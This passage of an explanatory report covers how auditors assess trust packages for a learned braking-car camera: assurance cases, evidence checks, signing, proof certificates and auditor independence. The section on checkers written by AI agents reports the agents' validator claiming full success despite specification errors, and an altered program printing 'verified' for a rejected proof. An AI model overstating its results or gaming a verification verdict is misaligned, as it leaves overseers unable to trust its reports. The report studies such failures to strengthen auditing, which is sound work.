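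Comparing the two versions would show the drawbacks of the explicit interface. Comparing the published bounds with the whole-car results would show whether the guarantees about the parts add up to a guarantee about the whole car. If 59 systems all met their bounds, the researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that such bounds fail for fewer than 5 per cent of similar systems. At a failure rate of around one in 1,000, each car might need 10,000 runs, or 590,000 for all 59, so most of the testing would have to be done in simulation.

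The bounds would also have to be useful. A guarantee of 90 per cent is correct but unhelpful for a car that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. Under the surprise conditions, the contracts should count as successful if the bound holds or if a check of their stated assumptions shows that the bound no longer applies. The most damaging result for the modular view would be that the car falls short of its bound while every stated assumption holds. Researchers could then look for a missing assumption or a shared cause.

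Such an experiment could not test failure rates as low as one in a billion. It would also have to include junctions where cars and pedestrians come and go, because success on a single lane would not answer Sifakis and Harel's objection about such traffic.

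## What an outside auditor needs in order to accept a trust package

An auditor deciding whether to approve the braking car cannot wait for an experiment of that size. The developer hands over a trust package, which is the assurance case and the artifacts and records that support it, and the auditor has to judge from the package alone whether to allow the car on the road.

### How an assurance case is built

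Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote assurance-case templates for autonomous systems with learned parts. Each case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about a property of the system, such as "the camera's distance error is under 2 metres". Evidence is factual material, such as a test log, and the argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence establishes the claim. A claim without justification is an assumption. Each claim also needs context, meaning the network version and conditions it applies to and the definitions it uses.

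"The car is acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the developer has to break it down. Bloomfield and colleagues allow five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a claim precise, for example by replacing "safe" with a distance, a percentage and a confidence.
- Decomposition splits a claim, for example into claims about perception, the controller and the brakes.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one, such as the network on the test bench for the network in the car.
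- Calculation or proof derives a claim from others.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a test log or similar record to the claim that it directly supports.

Each step relies on a side claim that justifies it. For the decomposition, the side claim is that the contracts for perception, the controller and the brakes together imply the distance requirement. Developers often leave side claims out of an outline to save space, but Bloomfield and colleagues want a real case to state and justify them. Side claims are a good place for an auditor to start. In the wheelchair example, the fault lay in an unstated side claim that the labelling guide covered everyone in the requirement.

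A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording in which low sun made the camera's distance estimate 3 metres too long. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that the test images came from the same drives as the training images. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the car, narrow the claim, or record the doubt as unresolved.

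### What the package should contain

The auditor first needs a definition of the operational design domain in measurable terms. "Rain but not snow" is too vague. The definition should give the heaviest permitted rain in millimetres per hour and the share of driving in each condition, and the auditor also needs an explanation of how the car detects that rain has turned to snow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities also ask which uses the applicant rules out.

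The list of hazards has to include both failing to brake and braking for no reason. The camera can contribute to these hazards by missing a vehicle, overestimating its distance, detecting it late or detecting one that isn't there. Making the network more sensitive usually reduces missed vehicles but increases false detections, so the package needs a limit for each.

The developer should calculate the camera's safety requirements from the hazards in a way the auditor can repeat. At 130 km/h, the top speed in the domain, the car needs 116 metres to stop behind a stationary vehicle, according to the earlier stopping formula. Adding 2 metres for sensor error and 3.6 metres for travel between checks means the car has to detect the vehicle at about 122 metres. An error of 2 metres is less than 2 per cent of that distance, which is demanding for a camera. Evidence that only covers distances up to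 80 metres would support a top speed of about 104 km/h.

The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) calls for evidence that the data are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. The developer should set the required amounts before collecting any data. If the plan called for 500 approaches to motorcycles in rain at night and the developer recorded 40, the package should include that gap and what the developer did about it.

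The training record covers the versions of the data and code, the settings, the random seeds, and the number of networks the team trained before choosing this one. It should also cover the tools. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, note that data pass through a long chain of libraries, often in Python, and that faults in these libraries can affect the network's accuracy. They recommend analyzing that code automatically, though they found no adequate tools for Python at the time.

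An auditor needs to see the assumptions behind each verification result: the network version, the inputs or scenario distribution, and the confidence. Agogino and colleagues want performance results from during development, after development, and after engineers have converted the network into the form that will run in the aircraft. In that conversion, engineers often round the weights to fit a small chip, which can change the outputs. The package should not present a proof of robustness around single images as evidence that the system is robust, since the 2020 report by Bloomfield and colleagues concludes that such proofs do not support that claim.

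Integration tests show how the whole car behaves in a closed loop. If engineers altered the car's software to run in the simulator, they have to justify applying the results to the unaltered version.

The Adelard templates divide runtime monitors into guards on the environment, on the system's health and on its behaviour. In the braking car, these could be a rain sensor, a check for a blocked lens, and the comparison of gap and speed from the section on runtime assurance. The package should give each monitor's threshold, its false-alarm rate, and evidence that the car can still recover when the alarm comes.

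An auditor needs a log of known failures that records the cause of each one and what the developer did about it. An empty log should worry the auditor, because a team that trains and tests a camera network for months will have seen it fail.

The last item is residual risk, the harm that the developer expects to remain. In the earlier importance-sampling example, the car failed behind motorcycles in rain in an estimated one situation in a million. The developer should report that estimate in the package, state that it depends on how often cars drive behind motorcycles in rain, and name the person who accepted the risk.

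### What the main methods demand

The NASA report by Agogino and colleagues lists evidence and offers suggestions for a certification process. It defines evidence as an artifact accompanied by a verifiable statement of fact, so test logs with no statement of what they show would not count. The list covers only networks that are trained on labelled data and do not change in service.

AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for arguing that one learned component is safe. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For each stage it gives the artifacts to produce and a pattern for the argument. AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, so a developer who chose the wrong *x* for the braking car could follow every stage without noticing the mistake. The Adelard templates cover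 more of the system, with separate arguments for the requirements and the hazard analysis.

AMLAS also calls for balanced data, while the NASA report calls for representative data, and the two can conflict. If one image in 1,000 shows a lorry at dusk, a representative set of 100,000 images contains about 100 such images, which may be too few to learn from. A balanced set would contain many more, but a failure rate measured on it will be wrong for real roads unless somebody reweights the results. The braking car probably needs a balanced set for training and a representative or reweighted one for testing.

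Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2020, concerns the quality of the argument and underlies the Adelard templates. Its standard is that no remaining doubt should be capable of changing the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to separate a true claim from a false one. One way to measure this is the ratio

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

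Even a camera that outputs random numbers passes the whole-car test in clear air, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the camera works, however often engineers repeat the test. Testing the camera alone is far more informative. A camera that fails once in 100,000 situations has a 97 per cent chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row, while one that fails once in 100 has a chance of less than one in a trillion.

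| Method | Scope | What the developer produces | Threshold for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agogino and colleagues | Learned components in aircraft | Evidence from requirements to integration | Left to a later revision |
| AMLAS | One learned component | Artifacts and an argument for each of six stages | Depends on the safety requirements supplied |
| Adelard templates | Whole system, including monitors and later changes | Claims, evidence and answers to defeaters | Assessor's judgement |
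| Assurance 2.0 | Any assurance case | An argument that survives attempts to defeat it | No doubt left that could change the decision |

These methods work best together. A developer could supply everything on the NASA list and still have a bad argument, and an argument that follows Assurance 2.0 may lack a kind of evidence that nobody thought to request.

### Which rules are in force

In aviation, the rules written for learned components are still drafts. EASA published proposed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation. The industry standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is being written by two bodies.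 SAE International (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft on its *WG-114* page, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

The European Union already has binding type-approval rules for fully automated road vehicles. They include criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks.

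The United Nations rules mentioned at the start come in two versions. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted for both on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet law, will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. If more than a fifth of the 62 parties object (at least 13), the regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template that each country has to adopt through its own process, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains for the United States.

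Both versions require a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A delegate explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* that they rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a commentary from a company that sells coverage tools, quotes passages requiring manufacturers to give their own metrics and targets for test coverage. The assessor then decides whether the coverage is reasonable.

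Two voluntary standards provide some of the detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should address but does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

| Rule or standard | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles | Law in force |
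| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted by vote, not in force; objections possible until 30 January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted by vote; binding only where a country writes it into its own law |
| EASA specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposal |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Published, voluntary |

The driverless-vehicle rules exclude driver assistance, so they do not cover the braking car while a person drives it. The US rule on emergency braking specifies track tests, and American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The car's camera would need a full safety case under the UN rules if it were used in a driverless car.

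### Auditing one claim

Suppose the package claims that "the camera's distance error is under 2 metres in the stated domain". This could mean the average error, the error in most images or the error in every image. The auditor asks the developer which is meant, and then how the team tested it.

| Question | Answer that suffices |
|---|---|
| What does "under 2 metres" cover? | Every reading, in at least 99.9 per cent of approaches to a vehicle, with 95 per cent confidence, for gaps up to 122 metres |
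| How did the testers know the true distance? | From a separate instrument, accurate to 0.2 metres even in rain |
| What counts as one test? | One approach, with no two from the same drive |
| Which network did they test? | The final converted version, on the car's own chip |
| What if the camera reports no vehicle? | The approach counts as a failure |
| Who had seen the test data? | Nobody who worked on the network, until its weights were final |
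| Where does the car depend on the camera? | In rain and behind narrow vehicles, with separate results for both |

The testers have to subtract the instrument's own error from the 2-metre limit. If the instrument can be wrong by 0.2 metres, a camera reading that differs from the instrument's by 1.9 metres may be 2.1 metres from the truth. The testers should therefore pass only camera readings within 1.8 metres of the instrument's.

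Counting images instead of drives can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a team tests 3,000 images from 60 drives and finds no failure. If the images were independent, the team could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. But images from one drive share the weather, the road and often the vehicle ahead. Sixty drives without a failure show only that, at the same confidence level, fewer than 4.9 per cent of drives contain one. Supporting the 0.1 per cent claim takes 2,995 independent tests without a failure, or about 4,740 if one of them fails.

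The last question in the table matters because the median hides camera errors whenever the radar and laser are both accurate. If a tenth of all situations involve rain or a narrow vehicle, an overall failure rate of 0.1 per cent could mean a rate of 1 per cent in those situations, where the car needs the camera.

Some problems call only for a correction, such as a missing tool version that the developer can supply. Three findings should lead to refusal:

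1. The testers left out missing readings. Their report lists no error above 2 metres in 3,000 approaches, but the raw log shows 12 in which the camera never reported the vehicle. Those are the most dangerous failures, and counting them gives a rate of 0.4 per cent, four times the limit.
2. The developers used the test data to choose the network. They tried 20 networks on the same 3,000 approaches and submitted one that passed. A network that just misses the requirement has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. With 20 such networks and independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The developer needs new test data.
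3. Nobody tested part of the domain. Rain at night makes up 4 per cent of driving, but the test data contain none. The camera might fail every time in those conditions, so the evidence supports 95.9 per cent instead of 99.9. The developer can test the missing conditions or remove them from the domain, provided the car can recognise them and stop relying on the camera.

An auditor would find the first two problems only by comparing the report with the raw logs and the training record, because a well-written summary could hide both. The auditor would also need to check whether the logs are genuine.

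### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

The strongest evidence against assurance cases comes from the Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case did not prevent the fire described earlier. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the work became a paperwork exercise because the people preparing the case assumed that an aircraft that had flown for some 30 years was safe. The manufacturer left over 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and over 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. An independent adviser supported the work without checking it properly.

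An auditor with the list of contents above could have found the open hazards by counting them. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, but appointing one doesn't provide protection if that person doesn't read the documents. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter cases that people could understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general criticism in 2011, that people who set out to argue that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They look for evidence that it is safe and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead.

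Defeaters are meant to answer this criticism by requiring the developer to write down why each claim might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. But developers who choose their own defeaters can choose easy ones. A team that tested the braking car only in daylight is unlikely to ask about rain at night. Outsiders should therefore propose some of the defeaters, as they did when Bloomfield and colleagues took their templates to two workshops with defence officials and experts from the United States and Germany.

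Few studies have measured whether such reviews find most of the flaws. William Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in real safety arguments while compiling a catalogue of common fallacies in 2006. This confirms that flaws occur, but it doesn't show how many a reviewer misses. Controlled experiments with planted flaws would measure that, but they seem to be rare.

Such an experiment would take few resources. Suppose someone plants 20 flaws in the braking car's package, such as a swapped test log or an untested condition. If the auditors find 15 of them and six real flaws, their detection rate is about 75 per cent, so the package probably had eight real flaws and two remain. But with only 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

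Two auditors working separately can make a similar estimate without planting flaws. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both auditors will tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones.

### Why nobody has agreed how much evidence is enough

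Agogino and colleagues leave open how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality. The UN rules compare the automated car with a competent and careful human driver. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they apply that comparison and does not presume that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same rule with different failure rates.

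Tests alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, so auditors also rely on evidence about the design and the development process. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a complete training record or a well-answered defeater into a lower estimated failure rate. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence in an assurance case as a research topic, and they expect many assessors to settle for judging confidence "adequate".

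The threshold also depends on how society values the possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the safety claim is false, *L* the harm from approving an unsafe car, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. Approval does more good than harm on average if

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If wrongly approving a car is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the auditor should accept at most a 1 per cent chance that the claim is false. If it is nine times as bad, the limit is 10 per cent. No engineering standard can derive the harms of these two errors, *L* and *B*, so a public authority has to choose them, or set the tolerable failure rate and confidence directly for each level of harm.

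Authorities would then need to check whether the claims in the packages they accept are true. Suppose 100 approved packages each give an upper limit on a car's failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. If the evidence is sound, at most about five of the cars should exceed their limits. If 20 do, auditors have been accepting too little evidence or the wrong kind.

Approving cars in stages would limit the harm while these records build up. To confirm a claim of less than one serious failure per million miles at 95 per cent confidence, a fleet has to drive about three million miles without a serious failure. An authority could allow a small fleet to drive those miles before permitting a larger one. The UN rules will require manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report significant safety events. If authorities kept those reports with the predictions in each safety case, they could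 start to base the threshold on experience.

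## Whether an auditor can check the evidence without trusting the builder

An auditor who compares the developer's report with the raw logs still needs to know whether the logs are genuine. The table lists three questions to ask about any test or proof in the trust package, with the answers for the hypothetical car that could not detect wheelchair users.

| Question | Ways to answer it | Answer for the wheelchair example |
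|---|---|---|
| Is this the artifact that the developer tested? | Hashes, signatures, provenance records | Yes, the car runs the tested weights |
| Did the developer carry out the test or proof correctly? | Repeated tests, qualified tools, proof certificates | Yes, the network finds 99.9% of labelled pedestrians |
| Was it the right test or proof? | Human judgement, independent tests | No, the labels leave out wheelchair users |

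### Matching the artifact to the test

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the test report includes the hash of the tested weights, an auditor can copy the weights from a car, compute their hash and compare it with the one in the report.

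The developer also signs the hash, which shows who vouches for it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition for AI security, recommends signing a single manifest that lists the hash of every file in the model. The auditor checks the signature, recomputes each hash and rejects the model if any hash differs from the manifest. The same method works for test images, labels and results. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the release of software that can sign models of any size.

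An insider could alter the weights after training ends but before they are signed, so CoSAI recommends signing each artifact as early as possible and checking the signature again just before loading the model. Rounding the weights to fit the car's chip produces a new file, which needs its own signature and a record linking it to the original.

A link in the chain of trust is a provenance record, a signed statement that someone made a given file by a given process from given inputs. A developer can also sign a statement about a property, such as a test score. If that statement turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is to trust the signer less in future, which does not prevent accidents that happen before the false statement is discovered.

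Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, try to rely less on the developer's word. Training runs inside a protected area of the processor, which signs a record of the software it ran, and a separate service keeps the records. They tested this on two small language models. The auditor still has to trust the chip maker and the record-keeping service, and the design does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. It also provides no way to check whether a label was correct when it entered the system.

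Ordinary editing can break the link between a signed photograph and the version in a dataset. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes VerITAS, a system that proves an edited photograph differs from the signed original only in permitted ways, such as cropping, without revealing the original. A carmaker could crop faces out of its test images and still use VerITAS to show that the images came from a real camera.

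### Repeating the tests

The most direct way to check a test result is to run new tests on scenarios that the developer has never seen. The order of events matters:

1. The developer gives the auditor the hash of the final weights.
2. The auditor draws scenarios at random from the operational design domain.
3. The auditor runs the network with that hash on those scenarios and scores the results.

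This order keeps the developer from tuning the network to the scenarios. A network that fails needs fresh ones.

Repeating a sample of the developer's tests is a weaker check. In the earlier example, the developer left 12 missing readings out of a report on 3,000 approaches. An auditor who repeats 100 of those approaches at random has a 33 per cent chance of including at least one of the 12, and would need to repeat about 660 for a 95 per cent chance. Comparing the report with signed raw logs would reveal all 12, if the recording equipment signed the logs before the developer could edit them.

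A repeated test may not give exactly the same numbers, even with the same weights and images. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can affect the answer, and different graphics processors add numbers in different orders. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding first gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. The protocol in *TAO* (2025) allows a small tolerance for each operation and, in a dispute, narrows the disagreement to a single operation that somebody can rerun with little computation.

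### Qualifying the tools

An auditor cannot check a proof about a network by repeating a few cases, and rerunning the same verifier would repeat any error it made. Aviation deals with this through tool qualification, which requires engineers to show that a tool works reliably before they rely on its output without checking it. The rules are strictest for tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators, and lighter for tools that could only miss one, such as verifiers.

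Neural network verifiers can give wrong results. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such case, and an unfinished newcomer had 955. Some mistakes come from faults in the code and others from rounding, since most verifiers use the same inexact arithmetic as the networks. To allow for rounding, earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny amount, so in principle a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. The organisers now require the input to meet the limits exactly.

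One way to gain confidence in a verifier is to prove its own code correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the central part of a verifier called VERAPAK, using a model of its algorithm to prove that this part always finishes and that its structure is correct. The proof doesn't cover the interchangeable routines that VERAPAK relies on to verify properties or find counterexamples.

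### Checking a proof without trusting the solver

Anyone can easily check a verifier's counterexample by running that input through the network. If the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the auditor has no input to run. To make this result checkable, the verifier can produce a certificate, a record of the steps of its proof that a much smaller program can check.

The tiny network from the discussion of proofs shows how this works. The claim was that y never exceeds 0.7 when x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. A certificate needs three entries:

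1. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so h₁ always equals x₁ − x₂.
2. If h₂ is zero, y equals x₁ − x₂. Take the limit x₁ ≤ 0.6 once and subtract the limit x₂ ≥ 0.1 once, which gives y ≤ 0.5.
3. If h₂ is active, y equals 2x₁ − 0.6. Take the limit x₁ ≤ 0.6 twice, which gives y ≤ 0.6.

The checker confirms that the two cases for h₂ cover everything and that the arithmetic is right. The verifier does the hard part, which is finding where to split the problem and what multiplier to give each constraint. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. If a faulty verifier supplies the wrong multipliers, the sums do not work out and the checker rejects the certificate, so only the checker needs to be trustworthy. Lean does the same job for the contract proofs in ScenicProver.

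Certificates for real networks are very large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) tested a certificate-producing version of the Marabou verifier on 180 queries about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The average certificate had about 302,000 entries. Many were facts that the verifier had derived but never needed, and removing them left about 53,000. Checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8, but solving took about 11 per cent longer.

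Without any removal, Marabou settled 123 of the 180 queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. The simplest removal method raised the number settled to 151, with a limit of five hours per query. The best verifiers in the competition settled all 180 within two minutes each, on faster hardware and without certificates. An auditor who insists on certificates therefore has to accept proofs about fewer and smaller networks, partly because verifiers have to switch off some shortcuts to produce certificates. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes to recover some of the speed by proving the claim for a simplified network and proving separately that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

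The checker can avoid its own rounding errors by calculating with exact fractions, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes. But the car's chip still rounds, so an exact proof about the mathematical function may not hold for the network as it runs. *TorchLean* (2026), which brings networks and certificate checkers into Lean, explicitly assumes that the real hardware matches. A safety margin helps by leaving room for rounding. The tiny network's output never exceeds 0.6, so a limit of 0.7 leaves ample room, but a limit of 0.6 would leave none.

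### Checkers written by AI agents

Writing a checker and proving it correct used to take experts a long time. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) reports that AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, have written checkers for several widely used solvers and proved them correct. These solvers don't analyse neural networks, but they support many other kinds of software verification. One of them, z3, now justifies its linear arithmetic with multipliers like those in the example above.

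For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers. They proved one correct in Isabelle, a proof checker. They wrote the other, which is faster, in Rust and verified it with Verus. Verus relies on the solver z3, so the agents made z3 produce a certificate for every answer it gave Verus. A human reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs.

The checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 queries from 20 programs, in about the time Verus had needed to verify those programs. Three of the programs were the checkers themselves, and the other 17 were small examples written for tutorials or to try out features of Verus, so the result is weak evidence about other software. For another solver, clingo, both checkers accepted 15,662 of 15,693 answers. The work also uncovered faults in five solvers and three existing proof checkers, some of which had accepted "proofs" of false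 statements, so auditors have good reason not to trust a solver's answers unchecked.

Philipp's list of what an auditor still has to trust includes Isabelle's core, the compilers, the part of Verus that reads the programs, the code that reads input files and prints verdicts, and the specifications. Some of these had faults. Four of six reviews of one specification found errors, although the agents' own validator had reported full success each time. In deliberate attacks, no false certificate got past the checkers, but one altered program printed "verified" for a proof that its checker had rejected. The agents fixed this by freezing the files that print verdicts. Nearly all the agents, including the reviewers, used the same AI model, so they may share blind spots.

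### When the weights or data are secret

A carmaker may refuse to give an auditor its weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the carmaker show that a result came from particular weights without revealing them. In outline:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the network, which fixes the weights.
2. Software rewrites the network's calculation as additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for operations such as ReLU.
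3. The developer runs the network on the auditor's image, encodes every intermediate value in a polynomial and commits to that polynomial.
4. A hash of the commitment determines the points at which the auditor will check the polynomial, so the developer cannot choose convenient ones.
5. The auditor checks the values at those points and accepts or rejects the result.

Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million of the about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, so a false calculation would almost certainly fail the check.

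*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing framework built around such proofs and reports how long they took on a desktop computer. For a network with 7,800 weights, producing a proof took 0.74 seconds, about 110,000 times as long as running the network, and checking the proof took 0.15 seconds. For image networks with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights, a proof took about 7.8 seconds.

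The largest image network took no longer than the smallest, even though it does 30 times as many multiplications. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the software padded every calculation to the same length. They ran each of these networks only once, so the timing needs confirming. If it is right, an audit of 2,995 approaches with 100 images each would take one such computer 27 days. That is practical, although a car's camera network may be much larger.

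The auditor still has to trust the cryptography and the software that produces the proofs. The fastest methods also need a setup in which nobody keeps certain secret numbers, because anyone who had them could forge proofs. The proof applies to a rounded version of the network, whose outputs may differ from the original's by up to 0.1 per cent. For a vehicle 122 metres away, that is 12 centimetres, which the testers would have to subtract from the permitted error.

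A more serious gap is that the proof covers the network whose hash the developer published, but the car might run a different one. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. To close the gap, the auditor needs either a signed report from the car's hardware or a copy of the weights from a car the auditor chooses. Protected hardware can also keep the weights secret during the test, and in earlier studies this took only 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal running time, but the auditor then has to trust the chip maker. The framework's own tests covered running a trained network for credit scoring, but not training or data preparation.

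### How independent the auditor is

These checks are of little use if the auditor wants the car to pass or has the same blind spots as the developer. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. They wrote it for audits of AI agents and for AI agents acting as auditors, so applying it to a car is an extension.

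| Grade | Who controls the auditor (principal) | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system (substrate) | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Same model, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, some shared tools | The company that runs the system |
| 2 | A separate firm paid by the developer | Different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody after an outside witness recorded it |
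| 3 | A body appointed and paid by a third party | No learned parts, or repeatable fixed checks | Nobody without breaking the protected hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a single weakness can be enough for a developer to get an undeserved pass. Suppose a firm paid by the carmaker tests the braking car with the carmaker's simulator and relies on its unsigned logs. The firm scores 2 for control but 1 for the shared simulator and 1 for the evidence, so the overall grade is 1. Replacing the firm with a government agency that used the same simulator and logs would not raise the grade.

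Shared tools weaken an audit in the same way that shared causes of failure weaken a backup sensor. If the auditor and the developer each miss 10 per cent of faults, with a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Adding more auditors of the same kind hardly helps, because *n* auditors with correlation ρ are worth only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, that number never reaches two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

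They also calculate that an internal team using an AI auditor from the same model family would catch and report only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure is illustrative, because it is based on assumed values, such as a 60 per cent chance that the team reports what it finds, rather than on data from real audits.

A genuine record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of web addresses that excluded 82 because the software might not have read the whole page. In 74 of those cases, it had stopped at its limit of about eight megabytes. A hash of half a page is still valid, and a signed camera log is still genuine if it stops when the disk is full. They therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which cases it was drawn from, and what was left out and why.

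### Deciding whether it was the right test

A proof can be valid and still address the wrong problem. Philipp found that a solver called Sundance ignored some of the commands in its input, so it solved a different problem and produced a valid proof of that answer. A checker can catch this by reading the original input itself, but no checker can catch a requirement that describes the wrong problem, because the requirement is what it checks against. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the result of a high grade on a badly designed audit "well-attested irrelevance".

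The wheelchair example would pass every technical check described here. The hashes would match, repeating the test with the same labels would give the same score, and a certificate would confirm the proof about the planner. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the secret training data include 500 labelled wheelchair users, but only if the auditor thought to ask for it.

An auditor with on-site access is more likely to know what to ask. In the developer's offices, the auditor can read fault reports that were not in the package, look at the drives that the team excluded from the test data, and ask the people who labelled the images which cases the labelling guide did not cover. A labeller might well remember leaving wheelchair users unmarked. The auditor can also choose a car from the production line and copy its weights, so that the audited network is the one on the road. But a developer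 can still conceal things, and an auditor who works alongside a team for months may come to share its assumptions.

An auditor can run independent tests without relying on what the developer discloses. The auditor chooses the scenarios from accident records and observations of real traffic, and measures the results with separate instruments. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, the auditor needs 598 independent encounters with pedestrians for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wheelchair user. An auditor who first asks a disability organisation which pedestrians the car might fail to recognise could expose a failure to recognise wheelchair users with a single test.

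## What model-based systems engineering adds at each design phase

An auditor examines the braking car's requirements, data and tests after the engineers have finished. Engineers use model-based systems engineering (MBSE) earlier, when a mismatch between a requirement and a dataset is still easy to fix. They design the system around one shared, machine-readable model instead of separate documents. Advocates expect this to reveal errors sooner and to produce much of the trust package as they work.

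### What a SysML model contains

The most widely used language for these models is SysML, from the standards consortium Object Management Group (OMG). A SysML model can represent a system's requirements, structure and behaviour, and the analyses and tests that check the requirements (OMG, 2025). For the braking car, the structure would include the sensors, controller, brakes and the signals between them. The behaviour would include the conditions for moving from normal driving to full braking. Typed links would record, for example, that the controller satisfies one requirement or that a certain track test verifies another.

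Linked documents can hold the same information as a model, but each document keeps its own copy. A top speed of 130 km/h might appear in the requirements, the brake specification and the test plan. If it changes, an engineer can use the links to find the affected documents, but has to correct each one. A model stores the speed once, and every diagram and table that shows it reads that stored value.

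A model can also hold the formulas that connect values. The detection range of 122 metres calculated earlier for 130 km/h assumes that the brakes slow the car at 6 metres per second squared. If track tests show only 3 on wet roads, the required range rises to about 230 metres. A modelling tool with a solver can recalculate the range and flag camera tests that stopped at 122 metres, whereas a link between two documents would still look correct.

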